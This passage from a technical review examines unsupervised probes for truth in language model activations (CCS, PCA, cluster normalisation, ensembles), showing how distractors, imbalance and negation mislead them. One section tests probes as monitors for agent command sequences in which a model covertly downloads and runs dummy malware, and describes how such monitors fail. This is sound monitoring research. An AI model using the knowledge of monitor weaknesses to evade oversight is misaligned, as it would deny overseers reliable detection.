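A less extreme imbalance removes part of the signal. Suppose the displacement along the truth direction is $+t$ for every right claim and $-t$ for every wrong one, apart from the effect of the word. If a share $q$ of the claims is right, normalisation subtracts $(2q-1)t$ from each displacement, so the average squared margin falls from $t^2$ to $4q(1-q)t^2$.

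| Share of right claims | Displacement, right claims | Displacement, wrong claims | Average squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $t$ | $-t$ | $t^2$ |
| 90% | $0.2t$ | $-1.8t$ | $0.36t^2$ |
| 99% | $0.02t$ | $-1.98t$ | $0.04t^2$ |
| 100% | 0 | no such claims | 0 |

At 99%, the truth direction has only a twenty-fifth of its original variance, so PCA can easily pick another direction. Even a probe that finds the truth direction would make many mistakes, because the correct claims lie so close to zero that a little noise changes the sign of their scores. Its AUROC would not fall, because normalisation shifts all the displacements by the same amount, which preserves their order.

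### Training on only wrong or only right solutions

Using Llama 3.1 8B, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as the derivation predicts. But when all were incorrect, both did about as well as with balanced data, or better.

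This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a classifier trained to separate the "Yes" texts from the "No" texts. CCS and PCA have no such labels and can use any variation that remains within the groups. The table above assumes that truth has the same strength in every claim, so no such variation remains. Suppose instead that four wrong claims have displacements of −6, −4, −2 and 0 along the truth direction, because some are more obviously wrong than others. Normalisation turns these into −3, −1, 1 and 3. The signs no longer indicate which claims are right, but the claims still vary along the truth direction. On a test set with both right and wrong claims, that direction can rank them correctly.

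The same reasoning suggests why correct solutions made a worse training set. Incorrect solutions can be wrong to different degrees, and some may look right to the model, while correct solutions may vary less. The labels probably add to this difference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the source of these solutions, checked the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so the incorrect group can include solutions with the right answer but a faulty step. Canavan and colleagues did not test any explanation, but measuring how much each group varies along a supervised truth direction could test this one.

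The scoring also helped, because it used only the ranking and chose the orientation with labels. A user who had only wrong solutions would not know the orientation or where to set the threshold.

### Rare malicious commands

The result for wrong solutions did not hold on a more realistic task. Each example in Ctrl-Z, a dataset of agents working on a computer, is a sequence of ten commands. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini tries to do its assigned task. In the malicious ones, it also downloads a dummy malware file and runs it at the tenth step. Canavan and colleagues kept 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks and used different tasks for training and testing. They trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, and ran the experiment with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

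When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, every method trained on them had an AUROC of at most 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the imbalance could not affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

The prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious, so "No" was the right answer for every safe sequence. The negative answer was also right for every incorrect maths solution, so its always being right isn't enough to make one-sided training harmless. Safe sequences may vary too little in how suspicious they look. One-sided training also wasn't the only difficulty, since Canavan and colleagues report low performance even with balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as length.

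Even these modest scores may overstate how well the probes recognise attacks. In the original experiment, a weaker model sometimes replaced GPT-4o mini's commands with its own. This happened at least once in 58% of the safe sequences that Canavan and colleagues kept, and in none of the malicious ones. A perfect detector of the weaker model's commands would therefore have an AUROC of 0.79 without recognising any attacks, because it would correctly rank 58% of safe sequences below every malicious one and tie on the rest. It is unknown whether any probe used this clue.

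Label searches can also fail when one class is rare. If 99% of command sequences are safe, labelling all of them "safe" makes every label easy to predict and is 99% accurate, but it finds no attacks. Internal Coherence Maximization uses contradictions to rule out uniform labels, but these are mostly missing here because command sequences from different tasks generally can't contradict each other.

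### Rebalancing without labels

The standard remedies for imbalance in supervised learning, such as repeating rare examples or giving them more weight, require labels. Canavan and colleagues suggest getting rough labels from a weak classifier, for example by prompting the model for answers, and then resampling the training set so that both predicted classes are equally common.

How much resampling helps depends on how rare malicious sequences are. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 sequences are malicious, and the weak classifier correctly classifies 80% of each kind. It flags 8 malicious sequences and 198 safe ones. Drawing half the new training set from the flagged sequences and half from the others raises the malicious share from 1% to only about 2%. If 100 of the 1,000 were malicious, the share would rise from 10% to 17%. If none were malicious, the share would stay at zero.

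Resampling can also make things worse. In the first example, 96% of the flagged sequences are false alarms. If these false alarms share a feature, such as unusual file names, that feature divides the resampled training set roughly in half and is easier for an unsupervised probe to find. Canavan and colleagues warn that both distracting features and questions without answers could cause problems for rebalancing. A question without an answer still gets a predicted label, so it enters the resampled set as if it had an answer.

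*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses a related method to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Its confidence loss turns the strong model's predictions into yes/no targets, with a threshold that makes exactly half of each batch positive. For unbalanced data, the paper recommends in a footnote estimating the share of positives from the weak model's predictions. In the example with 10 malicious sequences, this would give an estimate of 21% instead of 1%. Correcting the estimate requires knowing the weak model's error rates, and measuring those requires labels.

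Selecting only confident predictions does not solve the problem either. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues kept the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" predictions out of 512 in each round. Their datasets were roughly balanced. If only 1% of the examples had been true, the 512 would have included about five true ones, and at least 59 of the 64 "True" labels would have been wrong.

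A training set of comparisons can be balanced without labels. If it includes both "A is more suspicious than B" and "B is more suspicious than A", exactly one of the two claims is true whenever the question has an answer. But if 1% of sequences are malicious, only about 2% of random comparisons pair a safe sequence with a malicious one. The rest compare two sequences of the same kind, so most have no clear answer.

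A few labelled examples of the rare class may be more useful than any of these methods. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained supervised probes with 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, adding many negative examples instead of keeping the training set balanced raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, a test of model honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared. On text messages from a different source, AUROC changed by about 0.01 in either direction, and the probes caught slightly less of the spam. Imbalance itself did these probes little harm because they were trained with labels.

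## Why a low loss can point to something other than truth

Suppose every question has an answer and half the right answers are "yes". A low CCS loss may then seem to show that the probe has found truth. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model's activations represent which text of each pair is true.
2. This representation gives the two texts opposite and confident values, so a probe that reads it has a low loss.
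3. Few other features give a low loss.
4. Training finds a probe with a low loss.

Anyone can check the fourth premise without labels. The first two are plausible for simple facts, where supervised probes do well. The third matters most. Without it, a low loss fits several explanations equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to pass the test. Farquhar and colleagues challenge this with two theorems and a series of experiments.

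### Any set of answers can have a low loss

The first theorem concerns an arbitrary yes/no feature of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with the outputs

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The two values add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answer, $\tfrac12(p^+ + 1 - p^-)$, is just the feature $h(q)$.

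In the invented example, $h$ could be 1 for questions that contain a number. The probe then answers "yes" to the sum and prime questions and "no" to the cats and hot dog questions. Three of the questions have a correct answer, and the probe gets only one of them right, but its loss is still zero. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe's loss can only approach zero.

The second theorem starts from any probe, good or bad, and changes its answers to whichever questions one likes. To reverse an answer, replace $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$. The consistency term stays the same, because

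$$\bigl((1 - p^+) + (1 - p^-) - 1\bigr)^2 = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2.$$

The symmetric confidence term doesn't change either, because the replacement only reorders the four numbers it compares. The averaged prediction $\tilde p$ becomes $1 - \tilde p$, so the answer changes unless $\tilde p$ was exactly $1/2$. With $n$ questions, all $2^n$ sets of answers can therefore have the same loss.

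This proof requires the symmetric confidence term. Reversing an answer can change the original term, but the change doesn't depend on which answer is right.

### What linear probes rule out

The theorems allow a probe to assign any number to any text. A linear probe has less freedom, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove that such a probe can express an arbitrary feature or that training would find that feature. A defender of CCS can reply that the third premise only has to hold for features that lie along a direction in the activations.

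This restriction can be weak on the training data. As shown earlier, a linear probe can fit almost any set of training labels if each activation has enough numbers. A low CCS loss also requires the two texts of each pair to have opposite scores. For 600 pairs, fitting any set of labels while meeting this requirement takes at least 1,198 numbers per activation, which is slightly more than UnifiedQA has but far fewer than GPT-J has. Lengthening $\theta$ then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

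New pairs are a better test. A probe that has only memorised arbitrary answers is unlikely to give the two texts in a new pair opposite scores, so its loss on new pairs should be high. A low loss on new pairs is therefore evidence that the probe has found a real feature that regularly differs between the two texts, but it doesn't show which feature.

No one knows how many such features a model has. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Someone who believes a claim usually disbelieves its negation, so these beliefs satisfy the consistency term just as truth does. They also doubt that a researcher could list the candidates and pick out the model's own knowledge. This part of their case is a conjecture, as is the premise it opposes.

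If several features give a low loss, the geometry of the activations and the details of training determine which one the probe finds. Probes trained with different losses should then often agree, and Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. For comparison, two independent probes that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions. But two probes that track truth would also agree more often than independent ones if they failed on the same hard questions, so the agreement doesn't show which feature either method found.

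### Inserted words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added features to the prompts and checked which ones the probes predicted. They used T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B, and Chinchilla, an autoregressive model with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS and PCA, they tested k-means, which divides the displacements into two clusters.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review, followed by a sentence calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". The researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

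This is puzzling at first because both texts of a pair end in the same inserted word, so a probe that gave both a high value for Banana would have a high consistency term. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also represent combinations of features along separate directions, such as whether a text has exactly one of two features. The effect of "positive" on the activation then depends on the word that follows it.

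For example, suppose the displacement along one direction is 5 for every Banana pair and 3 for every Shed pair. Normalisation turns these into 1 and −1, two opposite groups like those in the mixture of maths and politics. The probe can then label every Banana review "positive" and every Shed review "negative". If the displacements along the truth direction are only 0.8 and −0.8, PCA selects the direction that distinguishes the inserted words.

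The results were less uniform in other tests. On DBpedia, a set of short texts to sort by topic, PCA and k-means still found the right topic with Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the inserted word. The instruction-tuned model was also more resistant to the inserted word. With T5-11B on DBpedia, every unsupervised method was near chance while a supervised probe succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the right topic was present in the activations but not salient. However, they report the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training data, where a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so this comparison is weak evidence.

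The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The effect was clear in Chinchilla and T5-11B after one mention of her opinion, but it took about five mentions to become similarly clear in the instruction-tuned model.

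Exactly one text of each pair agrees with Alice, so agreement already distinguishes the two texts and no combination of features is needed. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe might detect only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice. The experiment shows that the loss can favour something other than the right answer, but not that the probe detects a simulated person's beliefs.

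The experiment in which Alice always gave the wrong topic for companies comes closer to testing whether probes pick up an unstated opinion, because the prompt never stated Alice's answer to the final question. Almost half the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, and so did the probes on the instruction-tuned model. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models and could not reproduce the effect. The evidence that probes pick up an unstated opinion is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they pick up inserted text.

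### The wording of the prompt

The prompt can affect results even without a distractor. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The default asked whether an answer was true or false. The second told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third presented the same instructions as given to a "Professor Smith". With Chinchilla, both longer prompts improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic with the two T5 models.

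Laurito and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading statements. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA on differences | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with every prompt, so the information it needed was available each time. But the prompt affected whether an unsupervised loss selected that information. PCA almost matched the supervised probe with either longer prompt but fell 15 points short of it with the default. Someone without labels would not know which prompt to prefer, and the loss would not help them choose if each prompt makes a different feature stand out.

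### Low loss with chance accuracy

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b and measured both their loss and their accuracy. They used pairs of simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The last two columns of the table give the probe's average output for plain and negated sentences.

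| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

These losses are 15 to 67 times lower than the best constant probe's loss of 0.2, yet accuracy is close to chance. At the first two layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. At the third, they had learned another feature that was also unrelated to truth.

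The table's results come from small neural networks with one hidden layer, which matters for the first two rows. Normalisation gives the plain and negated sentences the same average activation, so a linear probe has the same average score on both groups. Unlike a nonlinear network, it therefore cannot put all the plain sentences on one side and all the negated ones on the other. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from a variety of methods, but their published figures don't show linear probes failing by separating plain sentences from negated ones.

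They also argue that no test of coherence can isolate truth. For any property of sentences, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is always one. Requiring the other axioms of probability as well rules out some properties, but many besides truth remain.

This argument needs a qualification, because a probe that scores texts by whether they are both true and commonly believed does not always get a low loss. If few people believe the true statement of a pair, neither text has the property, so both values are 0 and the consistency term is 1. To keep the loss low, the probe would have to apply the property to one text and its complement to the other. Levinstein and Herrmann also mention a more serious alternative to truth, the property of being believed by most people. It gives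 a claim and its negation opposite values wherever most people have a view, and it differs from truth precisely on the misconceptions a user would like to catch.

Their other objection applies even to an accurate probe. They imagine someone who predicts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs. Likewise, a probe may compute right answers from information in the activations even if the model doesn't use those answers. On this view, calling the probe's output a belief of the model requires evidence that the model uses the representation to do its task, which neither a low loss nor high accuracy provides.

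### Negation and the truth direction

Supervised probes can also misclassify negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained networks on labelled statements without negations and tested them on scientific facts outside the training set. Accuracy was 81–83% on plain statements, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% on negated ones. Adding the plain scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

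A score well below 50% means that the probe tends to get the answer backwards. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction in this subspace tracks truth whether or not a sentence is negated. They explain the backwards answers with a second direction, which tracks truth in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones.

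| Sentence | True? | Unnegated claim true? | Negated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is in Italy. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Italy. | yes | no | yes |

The second direction follows the middle column, which is the truth of the claim without its "not". Researchers often call this the polarity direction (polarity is whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), but it doesn't simply detect negation, which is the last column.

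Any two of these sentences differ in exactly two of the three columns, so no single contrast pair can isolate truth. The two affirmative sentences differ in truth and in the unnegated claim, and a probe that detects either one has a low loss. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" differ in truth and in negation. Normalisation can remove the average effect of negation from pairs like this, so they seem better suited to CCS, at least with a linear probe.

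Vicidomini measured how much the direction changes, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and four versions of each fact. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing the axis would give 0.921 on the negated facts, so it still separated true from false there, but in the opposite order. A general direction, built by adding the affirmative and negated truth directions, had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated facts.

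Building that general direction requires labels. When Vicidomini instead took the dominant direction of true/false pairs of both polarities, without marking which pairs were negated, it had a cosine similarity of 0.959 to the polarity direction and only 0.157 to the general truth direction. A short calculation shows why. Let $a$ be the average displacement from false to true in affirmative pairs and $n$ the same for negated pairs. Ignore variation between pairs, and suppose both kinds are equally common. With $g = (a + n)/2$ for general truth and $r = (a - n)/2$ for polarity, the matrix whose main eigenvector PCA finds is

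$$\tfrac12\,(a a^\top + n n^\top) = g g^\top + r r^\top.$$

If $a$ and $n$ have the same length, $g$ and $r$ are perpendicular, and PCA returns whichever is longer. It returns the general direction only if the angle between $a$ and $n$ is less than 90 degrees. In Vicidomini's measurements, the cosine between $a$ and $n$ was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees, which gives the polarity direction about 2.4 times the variance of the general direction. A probe along the polarity direction gets every affirmative pair right and every negated pair wrong, and its loss is low on both.

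Schouten and Bloem got a different outcome when they replicated the result of Bürger and colleagues without using labels to fit the directions. They wrote four sentences for each city, like those about Paris, formed all six possible pairs, and applied their difference form to Llama-2's activations. The first direction separated the sentences by whether they were true, the second by whether the claim was true without any negation, and the third by whether they were negated. Each feature differs in four of the six pairs, so the dataset doesn't favour any of them. Truth came first because its contrast was the strongest in this model. Vicidomini used a different model, different pairs and a different loss, so the results don't conflict, but they show that the top direction isn't always the same feature.

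Choosing different pairs could make the loss favour truth. Truth differs in four of the six kinds of pair, while the truth of the unnegated claim and the presence of negation each differ in only two of those four. A loss restricted to those four kinds would penalise both of these features for not differing in the other two. Logical structure can therefore help rule out grammatical features, but it can't rule out what most people believe, because common belief usually reverses whenever truth does.

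### Professors, punctuation and politics

Canavan and colleagues tested distractors on harder tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a maths problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and a claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In separate experiments, they altered a solution chosen at random by adding a professor's agreement with its answer, making its punctuation more emphatic, or changing its text to the past or future tense.

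The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and altering the tense by at most 2. The methods included probes trained on labelled comparisons between numbers, as well as prompting, so the problem isn't specific to CCS. A distractor has to be prominent enough to compete with the right answer before it defeats a method.

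In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues used a distractor that was already in the data. They took comments from LIAR, a collection checked by the website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked about correctness, the answers from all methods except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better.

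The Civil Comments dataset produced a similar pattern. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

Canavan and colleagues attribute these failures to salience, but they infer which feature is more salient from the same results. Measuring how much the displacements vary along supervised directions for each feature would check this separately. On LIAR, the model may also not know whether many of the statements are correct, whereas political leaning is often clear from the wording. This is less of a concern for the COPA probes that followed sentiment, because a second direction there did predict the right answer.

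### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before training. Their method first averages the two raw activations of each pair and groups similar averages into clusters. Then it normalises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster.

In the Banana example, one cluster would ideally contain the pairs with a displacement of 5 and the other those with a displacement of 3. Subtracting each cluster's average removes the distractor by leaving a displacement of zero in both. Truth should remain, because it raises one text's score and lowers the other's, so it cancels out of the pair's average and the clusters cannot form around it. The method depends on this assumption, which Laurito and colleagues say needs further investigation.

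They tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Distractor | Probe | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

With random words, cluster normalisation closes about 59% of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe, and about 70% for PCA, even though the researchers used the usual normalisation for the test data. With Alice's opinion, CCS improves as much as before but PCA hardly changes. The usual CCS probes mostly scored near chance on the reviews here, but only a few followed Alice, so cluster normalisation may do more than remove the opinion.

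On CommonClaim, clustering changed no accuracy in the prompt comparison by more than one point. Canavan and colleagues also found no appreciable gain for CCS or PCA on maths problems with a professor's opinion. One possible reason is that the professor names a number that changes with every problem, so the pairs may not cluster by which solution the professor supports. By contrast, Alice's opinion is always one of two words, which gives the pairs an obvious way to cluster.

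If a cluster is very small, normalisation can remove truth along with the distractor. This happens when every pair in the cluster has the same right answer. The method allows clusters of five pairs, and with balanced data there is a 1 in 16 chance that five unrelated pairs all have the same right answer.

### Ensembles of probes

An ensemble combines many probes in the hope that at least some track truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading principal components of the displacements, and weighted them in two ways.

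Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds probes to an ensemble one at a time, reversing any probe whose predictions differ from the current ensemble's on at least half of the training examples. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out. But if most of them partly follow the professor, aligning them should strengthen the professor's influence, so consensus helps mainly when the probes' errors are unrelated.

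The other scheme finds probe directions from unlabelled data, then gives more weight to the probes that do well on an easy task with labels, comparing numbers. Each probe's weight is proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where AUROC is measured on the easy task, and the weights add up to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

The principal-component ensembles may have succeeded on LIAR because truth lies along a later component than the first, as it did on COPA. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles make the results more robust to some distractors, but not reliably. They also scaled all the probes to the same variance to keep high-variance directions from dominating, but this made performance worse on maths problems with a professor's opinion.

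### Adding labelled easy examples

The last remedy is the weighted sum of CCS and supervised losses that Canavan and colleagues tested,

$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard, unlabelled}) + w\,L_{\text{supervised}}(\text{easy, labelled}),$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the labelled examples. A probe that reads only the professor's opinion can do no better than guess on the easy number comparisons, so the second term should steer training away from it. The labels also settle the orientation, if it carries over to the harder task.

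The combination helped only partly. One weakness in its formula is that the supervised term doesn't penalise a probe for following the professor as well as truth, because the easy examples contain no professor. Suppose that the two texts in each hard pair score 1 and −1 along the truth direction and 3 and −3 along a separate professor direction, while the easy examples score 1 or −1 along the truth direction and 0 along the professor direction. The table compares two invented probes, assuming that the professor is right half the time.

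| Weight on truth | Weight on professor | Supervised loss, easy | CCS loss, hard | Hard pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.0142 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.0002 | 50% |

Both probes classify every easy example correctly. On the hard pairs, the second probe's scores are 8 and −8 when the professor is right. When the professor is wrong, they are 4 and −4, with the wrong signs. The second probe therefore agrees with the professor every time, and its total loss is lower than the truthful probe's for any value of $w$.

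Labelled examples in which a professor is sometimes wrong would penalise the second probe. But someone would have to suspect the professor beforehand to include them, and Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about features that people cannot detect. More varied easy data may help by accident, but in their preliminary tests on the same maths problems, purely supervised probes performed about the same after other labelled datasets were added to the number comparisons.

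## Testing a probe and carrying it to new data

The remedies for distracting features work only sometimes, so anyone who trains an unsupervised probe has to test it. Some checks need no labels, but they can only detect a bad probe. Evidence that a probe is good has to come from at least some labelled examples, preferably ones that differ from the training data in the same way as the data the probe will be used on.

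### Checks without labels

Suppose a probe answers the same yes/no questions in two wordings, and its answers differ on a share $d$ of them. Each disagreement contains exactly one error. If a further share $e$ of the questions gets the same wrong answer in both wordings, the average error rate is

$$\frac d2 + e \;\ge\; \frac d2.$$

A probe that gives inconsistent answers on 30% of questions is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time, whichever of its two outputs is taken to mean "true". But measuring the error rate $e$ requires labels, and a perfectly consistent probe can have any error rate from 0 to 100%.

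The same calculation applies to a question and its negation, whose answers should be opposite, and to two training runs from different random starts. But 20 runs can find nearly the same direction and still do little better than guessing, as the CCS runs did on RTE. Evenly spread eigenvalues can be a sign that several features are competing, but they don't show which one is truth.

### Polar Consistency and the Contradiction Index

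*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* turns the negation check into two measures. The method, Polarity-Aware CCS, trains an ordinary CCS probe on pairs of statements about sensitive topics, one safe and one harmful, each followed by "Yes" and by "No". Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the probe's values for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h^+$ and $h^-$ the values for the harmful one. Polar Consistency is

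$$\mathrm{PC} = \tfrac12\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right]\cdot \operatorname{sign}(s^+ - h^+)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(h^- - s^-).$$

Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so both squares should be near zero. The signs make the measure negative if the probe prefers one statement when the texts end in "Yes" and the other when they end in "No". The Contradiction Index is

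$$\mathrm{CI} = s^+h^+ + s^-h^-,$$

which is large when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Low values are better for CI, and values near zero are better for PC. The first three rows below are the paper's own illustrations, and the last is a probe that has learned nothing.

| Probe | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
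| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

PC alone can't detect the useless probe in the last row, which is why the method also needs CI. Neither measure depends on which statement is harmful, so both can be computed without labels, but they can't determine the probe's orientation.

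PC is closely related to the CCS loss. If the probe is perfectly consistent on each statement, so that $s^- = 1 - s^+$ and $h^- = 1 - h^+$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{PC} = (s^+ + h^+ - 1)^2.$$

This is the CCS consistency term applied across the two statements instead of within one. It has the same weakness, because any feature that reverses between the statements satisfies it.

The researchers tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. On the larger models, the measures were similar for pairs built by negation and for a mixed set that also included rephrased pairs, with average differences of 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the two statements no longer contradicted each other. This changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322.

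The control shows that the probes respond to the word "not", but not that they respond to its meaning. A probe that only detected the word would score perfectly on both measures in the negated pairs, and would also fail once the word was gone. Accuracy is better evidence, because "not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a detector of that word could separate them with only about 53% accuracy. In the larger models, 28% of layers reached at least 75% accuracy. The median CI among those layers was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 of a constant probe, so even they separated the statements only modestly.

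The paper also reports better values for instruction-tuned models. It used labels to select the layers for part of its analysis. Because it trained every probe with the same CCS loss, its results compare models and layers but not losses. The results also concern harmfulness rather than truth.

### Permutation tests and random directions

With some labels, a researcher can ask whether a score is better than chance. The calculation has to include every step that used labels, and above all the choice of layer. Vicidomini's permutation test does so by rerunning the whole procedure, including the search over 29 layers, on pairs with randomly swapped labels. If $A_{\text{obs}}$ is the best layer's AUROC with the real labels and $A_b$ is the best layer's AUROC in shuffled run $b$ out of $B$, the estimated probability of doing at least as well by chance is

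$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

On the 45 pairs of well-known facts, none of the 200 shuffled runs reached the real AUROC of 0.938, so $\hat p = 1/201$, or about 0.005.

This is the smallest value that 200 repetitions can give, so it doesn't measure how good the probe is. Vicidomini reports the same 0.005 for a mixture of 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, where the AUROC was only 0.638. That score would not have been significant on the 45 well-known facts, where 5% of shuffled runs reached 0.664, because high scores are more likely to occur by chance when there are fewer pairs.

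The test takes little compute for an unsupervised probe, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the direction. Only the steps that use labels need rerunning: the orientation, the choice of layer and the scoring. The shuffling must respect any grouping in the data. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used 1,200 test items built from only 30 logical structures. They shuffled labels within each structure and, to estimate uncertainty, resampled whole structures instead of single items.

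Passing a permutation test means that the probe's scores are related to the labels. It doesn't mean that the probe tracks truth or that the loss helped. A probe that follows a professor's opinion will pass if the professor is usually right. A random direction would pass easily if it scored 63.9% on 400 questions, the average accuracy that Fry and colleagues found.

To credit the loss for a probe's accuracy, we therefore need to compare the probe with random directions on the same activations. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions for their "quirky" models. They used one kind of question to choose which end of each direction counted as true, then scored the direction on another kind, so scores could fall below 0.5. Reasonably accurate directions were still "somewhat common".

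### From easy to hard and from truthful to untruthful

The quirky models allow a more demanding test, in which the probe has to transfer to harder questions and to a context where the model gives wrong answers. Each of the 12 datasets has a difficulty ranking and a rule for Bob's errors. In the reviews dataset, for example, Bob's label depends on whether the text contains any of 2,000 positive words. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, where the model had learned to answer correctly, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts.

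They report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from a floor to a ceiling that a probe covers, as in Garg's measure. The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained with correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. A PGR of 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

All the probes in the table use contrast pairs. The last two columns give the results for the unsupervised probes when trained on all the data, including Bob's contexts and the hard questions.

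| Dataset | Logistic regression | CCS | PCA on differences | CCS, all data | PCA, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| City's hemisphere | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
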